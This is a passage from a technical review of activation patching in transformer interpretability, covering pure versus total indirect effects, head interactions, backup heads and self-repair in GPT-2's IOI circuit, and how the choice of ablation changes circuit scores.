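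Recording the random draws and reusing them makes the comparison exact, but the result can depend on how the software turns a draw into a token. Suppose a patch changes the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" from 50%, 50% and 0% to 50%, 0% and 50%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the vocabulary in some order, assigning each token an interval as long as its probability.

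| Order of the vocabulary | Draw below 0.5 | Draw above 0.5 | Share of answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| he, she, they | "he" stays "he" | "she" becomes "they" | Half |
| she, he, they | "she" becomes "he" | "he" becomes "they" | All |

Both versions have the same probabilities before and after the patch, but an answer of "he" would have stayed the same in one version and changed in the other. This is a classical identification problem, because the probabilities don't determine what would have happened to an individual answer. Knowing the sampling code solves it, but the solution depends on the order of the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with what the model has learned.

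Defining the effect on the probabilities themselves is usually better. In this example, the patch lowers the probability of "she" by 50 percentage points and raises that of "they" by the same amount, whatever the order. Making the model always choose the most probable token also avoids random draws, but the output then changes abruptly. On the IOI task, a patch that moves the logit difference from 0.1 to −0.1 would change the answer, while a larger shift from 3 to 0.1 would not.

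For properties of whole answers, such as toxicity, there are too many possible texts to add up their probabilities, so the researcher has to sample answers and estimate how often they have the property. Bloomz gave toxic answers to 7.5% of the prompts that Fotouhi and colleagues used. At that rate, with 1,000 independent answers from the intact model and 1,000 from the patched one, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. Samples of this size could not reliably detect an effect of one point. More samples help, because the effect is identified and only the estimate is imprecise.

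Longer answers also make it unclear what to patch. Once two runs have produced different words, the activation at the tenth word of one answer has no natural counterpart in the other, which may have only six words. An experimenter can force both runs through the same text and measure the next-token probabilities at each point, which keeps the generated words from carrying any of the effect. If the runs can diverge, each new word depends on the prompt and influences both the head's later activations and the rest of the answer, so the generated words become recanting witnesses too.

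## How large the interaction is in real networks

In the toy network, noising gives 7 and denoising gives 3, and they differ only because the formula contains a joint term. If interactions in trained networks were small, researchers could ignore the difference between the pure and the total indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in several models and found that the size of the difference depends heavily on the task.

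### Ranking every head twice

The study covers GPT-2 small, medium and XL, and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged each head's noising and denoising effects separately over the prompts in a task, using exact patches rather than gradient estimates. They ranked the heads by each average and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small.

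| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | A noun is singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A word that indicates gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | Three new names, none of them repeated | 0.509 |

Which effect a researcher uses makes almost no difference for agreement but a large difference for the last two tasks, where the correlations are lower still in bigger models. The correlation is only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 have no Greater-Than result because they don't produce a two-digit year ending as a single token.

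A low rank correlation can be harmless, because many heads do almost nothing on a given task and their order in the ranking has no practical consequence. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and GPT-2 small has 144, so these heads may account for some of the drop in correlation in larger models.

They don't account for the IOI result in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues list the average effects of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. From these, the rank correlation among those heads alone is about 0.17, well below the figure for all 144. The interaction is larger than the pure indirect effect in 16 of the 26. Its median size is 0.37, while the model favours the right name by about 3.5 on average.

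The choice of effect therefore changes which heads a researcher would find. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described includes 19 of the 26 heads with the highest total indirect effects and 14 of the 26 with the highest pure indirect effects. Only 10 circuit heads are in the top 26 by both measures.

### Similar prompts or reversible ones

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the prompts. By the curvature result, the interaction can only be small when the network processes the two prompts almost identically. Making a noun plural is a small change, whereas using three unrelated names removes the repetition that much of the IOI circuit detects.

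How far the activations move matters, but it is hard to judge from the text, and the number of changed words is a poor guide to it. The Greater-Than prompts differ in a single two-digit number, yet their correlation is about the same as for IOI with every name replaced.

The two correlations may also be high because the baseline prompt in both tasks is itself a normal example of the task. "The keys" tests agreement just as well as "The key" does, and a sentence in which Mary gives the bag is as good an IOI prompt as one in which John does. If a data set contains such pairs equally often in both orders, interactions of any size cancel out, as they did in the toy network. In a random sample, the two orders would be slightly unbalanced, and a few heads with small effects would change rank.

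The other three tasks can't be reversed in this way. A prompt with three unrelated names has no right answer, almost any later year is correct after a year ending in 01, and the gender task compares a stereotype with its opposite. The values of 0.996 and 0.919 could therefore mean either that interactions are small or that they cancel in the average. Averaging the absolute size of the interaction over pairs of prompts would show which.

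Distance probably matters. The interaction grew when Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from one prompt's values to the other's, keeping the task and prompts fixed. The comparison between tasks is weaker evidence because the tasks differ in more than distance.

### Why the 2020 study found so little interaction

Vig and colleagues found that the pure and total indirect effects of attention heads were close on average, while another study found a rank correlation of 0.603 for gender bias. The two studies measured different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

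| | Vig and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Winobias, with "she" changed to "he" | Five tasks, one of them on gender bias |
| What the patch replaces | A head's attention weights | A head's output |
| Output scale | Ratio of two probabilities, relative to the baseline ratio | Logit difference, for IOI and Greater-Than |
| Comparison | One point for each head and example | Ranks of average effects |

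The newer gender task also comes from Vig and colleagues, but it presumably uses their profession prompts, such as "The nurse said that". A correlation of 0.603 on Winobias would count against the explanation that changing a pronoun barely alters the prompt. Vig and colleagues patched neurons but not heads on the profession prompts, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The output scale is unlikely to explain the difference. On Winobias, changing the pronoun raises the probability ratio in GPT-2 small by 25% on average, which raises its logarithm by 0.22, so the two scales nearly agree over this range. The 0.22 increase is only about a sixteenth of the model's usual logit difference on IOI, so Vig and colleagues tested additivity where there was little room for departures from it.

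### Compiled networks have almost no interaction

Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr produces such networks by compiling a hand-written program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a collection for evaluating interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero for nearly half of the combinations of mediator and inputs in which patching changed the output.

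This is because Tracr builds a network that stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can therefore interact with its bypass only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the two inputs.

In a program that checks whether a text contains more a's than b's, the two counts interact. Suppose the baseline text has two of each, the changed text has three a's and one b, and the mediator is the count of a's. Patching in only the new count of a's gives three against two, and keeping the old count while the b's change gives two against one. Either change is enough for the answer "more a's", so the output is 0 for the baseline and 1 in the other three cases, and the interaction is −1.

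On the 99 programs without interaction, noising and denoising always give the same score. A method that doesn't distinguish the pure effect from the total one will therefore do as well there as a method that does, and a good result is weak evidence of how either would perform on GPT-2. The separate effects of components may still not add up in these programs, because components that copy one another in a chain have overlapping effects even if none of them interacts with its bypass.

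### Sums that miss the joint effect

Interactions between components matter whenever a researcher adds up the components' separate scores. In the Greater-Than task, the losses from ablating MLP1 and MLP2 separately add up to only about four-fifths of the loss from ablating both together.

That result comes from mean ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the measurement with activations from each prompt's own partner, and the cross-component interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 fell from 0.216 to 0.194. The interaction kept its sign in all six pairs among the first four MLPs and changed by at most 0.05, so the overlap between MLP1 and MLP2 is not caused by averaging.

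The discrepancy is larger for whole groups of heads. On IOI with unrelated names, noising the 26 circuit heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. If the two groups acted independently, noising all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19. The actual drop is 3.68, less than for the circuit alone. Noising all the heads lowered the logit difference less than noising the circuit in 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts, so the result isn't due to a few extreme cases.

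This is because the 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is noised. Noising them as well then raises the logit difference by about 1.08. A score measured for these heads in the intact model therefore has the wrong sign for the model with the noised circuit.

### Measurements by other groups

The comparison of rankings across tasks and models and the Tracr result both come from a single preprint. Other recent studies measured related quantities, but not the gap between the pure and total effects of heads.

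*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small once by noising and once by denoising, keeping the two circuits at similar sizes. It classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The results on IOI were as expected from these labels. Removing two AND connections into the same component did about as much damage as removing one, removing one OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more than removing one.

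Estimates of how common each kind is vary with the search method. A greedy search, which tests connections one at a time, found roughly equal numbers of the three kinds, so about two thirds of the connections appeared in only one of the two circuits. A method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections. Both methods also use a cut-off, so a connection that just passes it under noising and just fails it under denoising counts as AND, even if its two effects are nearly equal. ADDER connections also contributed much more to the output than the other kinds, so counting connections probably exaggerates the importance of interaction.

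Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured additivity among sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and position, removed random subsets of them, and recorded the output. They fitted a model that predicts the output by adding up a fixed effect for each feature, and tested it on subsets not used in the fit. Their measure is the share of the variation in output that this model does not predict.

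At the main layers studied, the unexplained share for a typical prompt was small, ranging from 0.015 for IOI in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task.

The pure and total effects can differ widely even when the share on this measure is small. If the two features were the bypass and the mediator of the toy network, the four outputs would be 0, 2, 3 and 9. An additive model would leave only 9% of their variation unexplained, although the mediator's effect is 3 or 7 depending on the bypass. An AND gate with two inputs would score only 33%. Ma and colleagues also removed features within a single prompt, so their experiment tests how features combine with each other, not how a feature's effect changes when the rest of the network receives another input.

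Their results support the idea that interactions grow with the size of the change. When they removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The unexplained share was usually higher in early layers, where more of the network still has to process the change. For Greater-Than in Llama, it fell from 0.32 at layer 8 to 0.06 at layer 21, then rose to 0.21 at layer 27.

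Additivity also depends on how one divides the activation into components. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features with random mixtures of them that span the same subspace and have the same sum. The unexplained share was higher for the mixtures in all 18 combinations. For agreement in Mistral, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 on the same prompts.

The additive model did much worse when Ma and colleagues added features to the network instead of removing them. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 directions on 1,400 exam questions. An earlier study had published the directions for improving Llama's answers, and each was applied at a different layer. Separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%. Some of the non-additivity may come from using accuracy as the output measure, since it changes only when an answer switches between right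 and wrong. Still, choosing the directions one at a time would give an engineer a poor idea of their combined effect.

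## Whether a component with a backup counts as a cause

Name mover head 9.9 attends from the last token of an IOI prompt to "Mary" and raises the logit for that name. Replacing the head's output with its output on a prompt about other people lowers the logit difference by only about 0.3, less than a tenth of its usual value, because other components make up for most of the loss. Someone who judges heads by how much removing them changes the output would conclude that 9.9 hardly matters, although it contributed much of the logit difference in the intact run. Whether that conclusion is wrong depends on what we mean by a cause.

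### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Hume sketched in 1748 and David Lewis made precise in 1973. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not have happened otherwise. Patching and ablation test for this kind of dependence.

In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the rocks shatter it. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so the shattering depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. The shattering still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, but her rock clearly broke the bottle.

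Simple networks can represent both cases. The input x is 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the changed one, and a component S copies x. In overdetermination, which is the earlier OR gate, a second component B also copies x. In preemption, B switches on only if S is 0 when x is 1, so B = x(1 − S), and the output is S + B.

| Case and component | Restored alone on x0 (pure indirect effect) | Removed alone on x1 (total indirect effect) | Removed on x1 while the other stays at its clean value |
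|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination, S or B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preemption, S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Preemption, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one component does not lower the output in any of these cases. With preemption, holding B at its clean value shows that S produced the output. B is off on both prompts, so patching its activation from one prompt to the other changes nothing, and B looks unconnected to the task. Removing S and B together reduces the output to 0 in both networks.

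Simple ablations find the first component in a case of preemption only if its backup is incomplete. Mueller writes that they would miss only the backup, but removing S here has no effect either. He also recommends injecting a high activation into a component on inputs where it is normally inactive. On the baseline prompt, forcing either S or B to 1 turns the output on in both networks, so injection finds even the preempted B. Denoising misses B because its activation on the changed prompt is also 0.

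He regards the backup heads of the IOI circuit as a case of preemption. When he wrote, no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expects parallel contributions usually to add up, so that each one's share of the effect can be measured.

### One head that is hardly needed and one that can't act alone

The best data on single heads come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who patched every head of GPT-2 small in both directions on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The baseline prompts contained three unrelated names. The table gives average effects on the logit difference and each head's rank among the 144.

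| Head | Group | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total indirect | Rank by pure | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
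| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but the effect of removing it from an intact run is only about 11% as large. Removing head 9.6 even slightly improves the model's answer.

Head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern. Removing it hurts performance more than removing any name mover, but restoring it alone on the baseline prompt has almost no effect. Its signal affects the answer only by changing which names the later heads copy, and those heads can't copy "Mary" or "John" from the baseline prompt because neither name appears there.

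A ranking by total effect therefore puts head 9.6 near the bottom. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by pure effect and between 15 and 128 by total effect, though only one of them, 9.0, drops out of the top 26. The top 26 by pure effect misses more of the circuit, leaving out eight of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, all of which are in the top 26 by total effect.

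The cross-component interactions fit the idea that these early heads work through the S-inhibition heads. In all 36 pairs of one early head and one S-inhibition head, each head has a smaller effect when the other is removed. The largest reduction, 0.503, is for heads 5.5 and 8.6. An analyst who used only pure effects would miss the part of the circuit that detects the repeated name.

### What makes up for a missing name mover

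The negative interaction of 9.9 resembles that of a component with a backup, as in an OR gate, but the bypass contains everything else that differs between the prompts. We therefore can't tell from the negative sign which components compensate, or whether any of them is a backup.

The backup heads show that the sign of the interaction is unreliable. The four that behave like name movers all have negative interactions. If they took over when the name movers were removed, their effects should increase, but the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 change by less than 0.02. Head 10.2, which attends equally to both names, has an interaction of only −0.074, but its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 has almost no interaction, yet it goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

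If removing the name movers increases a head's effect by some amount, removing that head increases the name movers' effect by the same amount, so we can use these increases to compare how much different heads compensate. For the eight backup heads tested one at a time, the increases sum to about 1.06, and more than half of that comes from 11.2. The effect of negative name mover 10.7 alone increases by about 1.52, from −1.25 to +0.27, when the name movers are removed.

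So the largest compensation measured here comes from a head that had been suppressing the right answer and stopped doing so. Similarly, if a manager overrules half of an employee's proposals and the employee leaves, the company loses less than the number of proposals suggests, even though nobody has taken over the job.

This may also explain much of the gap between the pure and total effects of 9.9. When the experimenter restores 9.9 on the baseline prompt, it promotes "Mary", but "Mary" is not in that prompt, so the negative name movers cannot attend to it. They probably don't cancel any of the boost there, whereas on the clean prompt they cancel part of it. In contrast, removing any single backup head increases the effect of losing 9.9 by at most 0.146.

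### When removing more costs less

Removing groups of heads doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier measurements of interaction, removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

The second number, 3.68, is the total effect of changing the prompt. Only attention heads move information between positions, and both prompts end in the same word, so once every head has its baseline output, the final position computes what it would have computed on the baseline prompt. Removing the circuit alone produces 129% of that effect, because the remaining heads then push the output towards the wrong name. The effect of removing a group of heads can therefore exceed the total effect, so it can't be the share that the group contributed.

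*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in the other direction. Removing the three name movers together changed the model's logit difference by 0.28 out of 2.57. Removing them along with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

They also prove that the usual measurements on the intact model can't detect some backups. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same removal cost of zero, so any score calculated from these three quantities must treat them alike. Their solution is to measure each candidate twice:

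score = (size of the candidate's effect after removing the known heads) − (size of its effect in the intact model).

A dormant backup gets a positive score and an irrelevant component gets zero. The difference captures the candidate's interactions with every subset of the removed heads, without requiring a list of the subsets. With the name movers as the known heads, the score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score calculated on the intact model and 50% for chance.

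As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. Removing these sets gave only 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to general damage.

However, the 94% is less independent of the method than it seems, because the labels come from much the same experiment as the score. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backup heads by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then had an effect above 2%. The method also requires the analyst to know the primary heads already, and these are harder to find if their backups mask their effects.

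### Self-repair beyond one circuit

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect in the circuit sense, meaning how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. They compared this with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

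They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output, but in most layers it was smaller. On one prompt, for example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

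Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without it. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward a network for tolerating failures.

Their experiments removed whole layers on a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved to single heads and ordinary training text, with a million tokens for most of the models. They define

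self-repair = change in the logit of the correct token − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later heads across model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

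Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final stream by a factor S that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division shrinks everything else less. If S′ is the factor after removal, and no later head or MLP responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

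If the original logit is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, losing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Rescaling matters less if the output is a difference between two logits. With a logit difference of 3, the same ratio adds only 0.06. The amount of self-repair therefore depends partly on the output measure.

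### Backups and counterweights

McGrath and colleagues also found MLPs that lower the logit of the model's favoured answer, and that lower it less when an earlier attention layer no longer raises it. They call this erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP then subtracts 0.7 as a result. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the MLP's subtraction disappears too. By the definition above, the difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has replaced the head.

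If the MLP subtracted the full 1, the MLP would depend on the head and the output would depend on the MLP, but the output would not depend on the head. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks. The boulder made the hiker duck, and the hiker survived by ducking, yet it would be strange to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life.

Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to small groups of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less after the head was removed.

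Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these core neurons gradually from their normal activation to the one on the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

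contribution = constant + slope × strength of the core signal.

Units with a negative slope, called counterweights in the paper, oppose the core, and they oppose it less as its signal weakens. Fifty-two units were counterweights, and the other 16 passed the signal on. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

A straight line alone doesn't rule out a backup, because B = x(1 − S) in the preemption network also rises in a straight line as S weakens. In the intact run, B contributes nothing, whereas a counterweight makes the answer worse. Ahmad and colleagues report such opposition in the intact models, which is stronger evidence for their case than the straight line. But they chose the 81 units because the units' weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for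 other components. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, compared with the earlier estimate of 30%. They measured the output as a difference between logits, which may explain some of the gap.

Other evidence suggests that both mechanisms exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As it did so, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that suppress copying suppressed less, until almost no suppression was left. A second experiment left the ten heads in place but hid their direct output from selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly changed, which is hard to explain if both are counterweights reading the same signal directly.

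Layers can also cancel each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the previous layer's. In those models, direct effects may overstate how much of a layer's output remains. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain the behavior of its IOI circuit, although head 10.7 cancels some of the name movers' output there.

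Some behaviours seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched the rest of each network for a replacement. It found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour, although it notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

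### Needed, sufficient or responsible

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect and complete self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The two descriptions don't conflict if we separate whether the model can produce its output without the head from whether the head helped produce that output.

An engineer who plans to delete 9.9 should look at the total indirect effect, which measures how much removing it changes the output. The low value is correct for that purpose, wherever the compensation comes from. The pure indirect effect measures whether a component is sufficient to produce the answer. It is almost zero for 5.5, which is also correct, because 5.5 can't produce the answer without the right names in the prompt.

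Neither number measures what 9.9 contributed on a run in which nobody intervened. A closer measure is the effect of removing 9.9 while all later components keep their clean outputs, because those components then can't compensate. The same method identifies Suzy's throw as a cause when her rock arrives first. For this problem, McGrath and colleagues suggest the theory of actual causality developed by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Roughly, his definition counts something as a cause if changing it would change the outcome while some other variables keep their actual values. If both rocks hit at once, the two throws together are the cause, and each is part of it.

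Sets of this kind occur in language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose joint removal makes a chosen class of answer more than 50% likely. The search found 50 such sets with two or more heads, and removing only one of a set's heads was never enough. Almost every head in a set was needed for the result, but this was mainly because the search discarded the heads that weren't.

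Holding other components fixed can also give odd results. Suppose a head adds 1 to the output and an MLP cancels it by subtracting 1. Removing the head while holding the MLP fixed lowers the output by 1, so the head seems to have supported an output that would have been the same without it. The pure and total effects are both zero in this case, which seems the better description. For a head with a true backup, the total effect is also zero but the pure effect is not, so running the patch in both directions distinguishes the two cases.

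On this account, head 9.9 is a cause of the model's answer on IOI prompts, even though removing it has little effect on that answer. A dormant backup is not a cause, since it contributed nothing to the answer. But someone who wants to stop a model from producing a behaviour still has to remove the backup, although removing it makes a difference only once the components that normally produce the behaviour are gone.

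## Whether the replacement value decides the answer

The figures for head 9.9 all come from baseline prompts with three unrelated names. The same head could get a different score with another baseline, or with a fixed value in place of a recorded activation. Most experiments on how these choices affect scores are from 2023 and 2024 and use GPT-2 or models of similar age. More recently, researchers have measured how far a patched network is from any state that a real prompt produces.

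### Noise or a second prompt

Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle layers by adding noise to the subject of a sentence and then restoring parts of the normal run. Zhang and Nanda repeated this on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, either adding noise to the subject or replacing it with the subject of the paired prompt, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In both versions they restored the original MLP outputs at the subject's last token, several neighbouring layers at a time. The restored activations were the same, so only the state of the rest of the network differed.

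The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise and a much weaker one with swapped subjects. The highest effect was two to five times as large with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together. But in another model, GPT-J, swapped prompts gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks.

On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, either by adding noise or by swapping in the other name. The two methods identified different heads, all of them in the known circuit. With noise, duplicate token head 0.10 seemed to work against the right answer, though Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The noise had largely destroyed the attention pattern that makes this head useful.

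Noise also disrupted the name movers, which normally give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the newly correct name, but after noise they gave the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise therefore seems to break the mechanism as well as remove information from it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped prompts where possible, though they call their evidence tentative.

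Broken mechanisms can't explain every disagreement, because results also differ between baselines taken from ordinary prompts. Each baseline removes different information, and different heads carry that information. Most of the name movers were missed when the second mention of the repeated name was changed, while almost every method found all three when the first mention and the other name were changed. The rank of induction head 5.5 also depended on which normal sentence was the baseline.

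The output measure can also hide a head's effect. In the runs with swapped names, the model gave the originally correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant −0.027 or lower. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected it using the logit difference. With three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and they detected neither negative name mover using probability.

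### One circuit with many scores

Researchers usually test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and reporting how much of the model's performance remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then changed one choice at a time for the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported that 87% of the logit difference remained.

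| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections outside the circuit instead of ablating heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, not only where the circuit says a head is inactive | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |

A score over 100% means that the isolated circuit gives the right name a larger lead than the whole model does, so it is a worse match than a score of 100%. The original test was lenient in one respect, because it kept every connection between heads in the circuit, including some that the circuit's diagram leaves out.

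The number of prompts averaged can also affect the result. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% with an average over only about four prompts. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards them, while an average over more prompts removes information about names altogether.

A similar push is clearer in a task where Pythia-2.8B has to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all activations with averages left the model at about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from another prompt reduced accuracy to 0%, because the other athlete always played a different sport. The circuit for this task also scored 0% with activations from another prompt. This doesn't count heavily against the circuit, because the researchers who found it were looking for where the model recalls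 the athlete's sport and hadn't claimed to describe everything else the model needs for the task.

Even in a compiled network, whose program is known exactly, the correct circuit depends on the replacement value. One Tracr network computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same in every text. Replacing its activation with one from another text (resampling) therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) removes the position information. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling, and none of their three search methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling and had every method search over connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

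### Does a clear question settle the method?

In a forum post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues concede that there is often no clearly correct ablation method, for example when choosing between averages and single prompts. One commenter objected that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation, such as zero for someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The reply was that this was the point of the paper, since the choice of ablation helps to define the task.

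In the paper, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation if it should include only what chooses between names. Another comment pointed out that mean ablation using an average over ordinary web text would also remove the model's tendency to predict a name, and the reply accepted that the term "mean ablation" is incomplete unless the data set is specified.

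A clear question rules out many methods, but "from scratch" doesn't single out zero as the replacement value. Zeroing a component had twice the effect in the shifted toy network that it had in the original, although both networks computed the same function. To make the question precise enough, one has to specify what the later layers should receive instead, which means choosing the replacement.

The commenter also regarded mean ablation and resampling as easily computed approximations to a better quantity, the average output over all replacement activations. The approximation can be poor. In the version of the toy network that reads m², the average activation gives an output of 3.75 on x1, while the average output over random draws is 5.5. The reply's argument for averages was that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong answer. Averaging over many draws would reduce this bias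 on IOI, but in the sports task every permitted draw comes from an athlete in the wrong sport.

### What optimal ablation gains

Li and Janson compared optimal ablation, which uses the least damaging constant, with the other replacements on every head and MLP of GPT-2 small on IOI. The table's second column gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under the method in the first column, for the median component. The third column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from paired prompts.

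| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Paired prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Zero ablation therefore changes the ranking of the components as well as the size of their effects. The optimal constant gives the results closest to those from paired prompts, and it doesn't require anyone to design the pairs.

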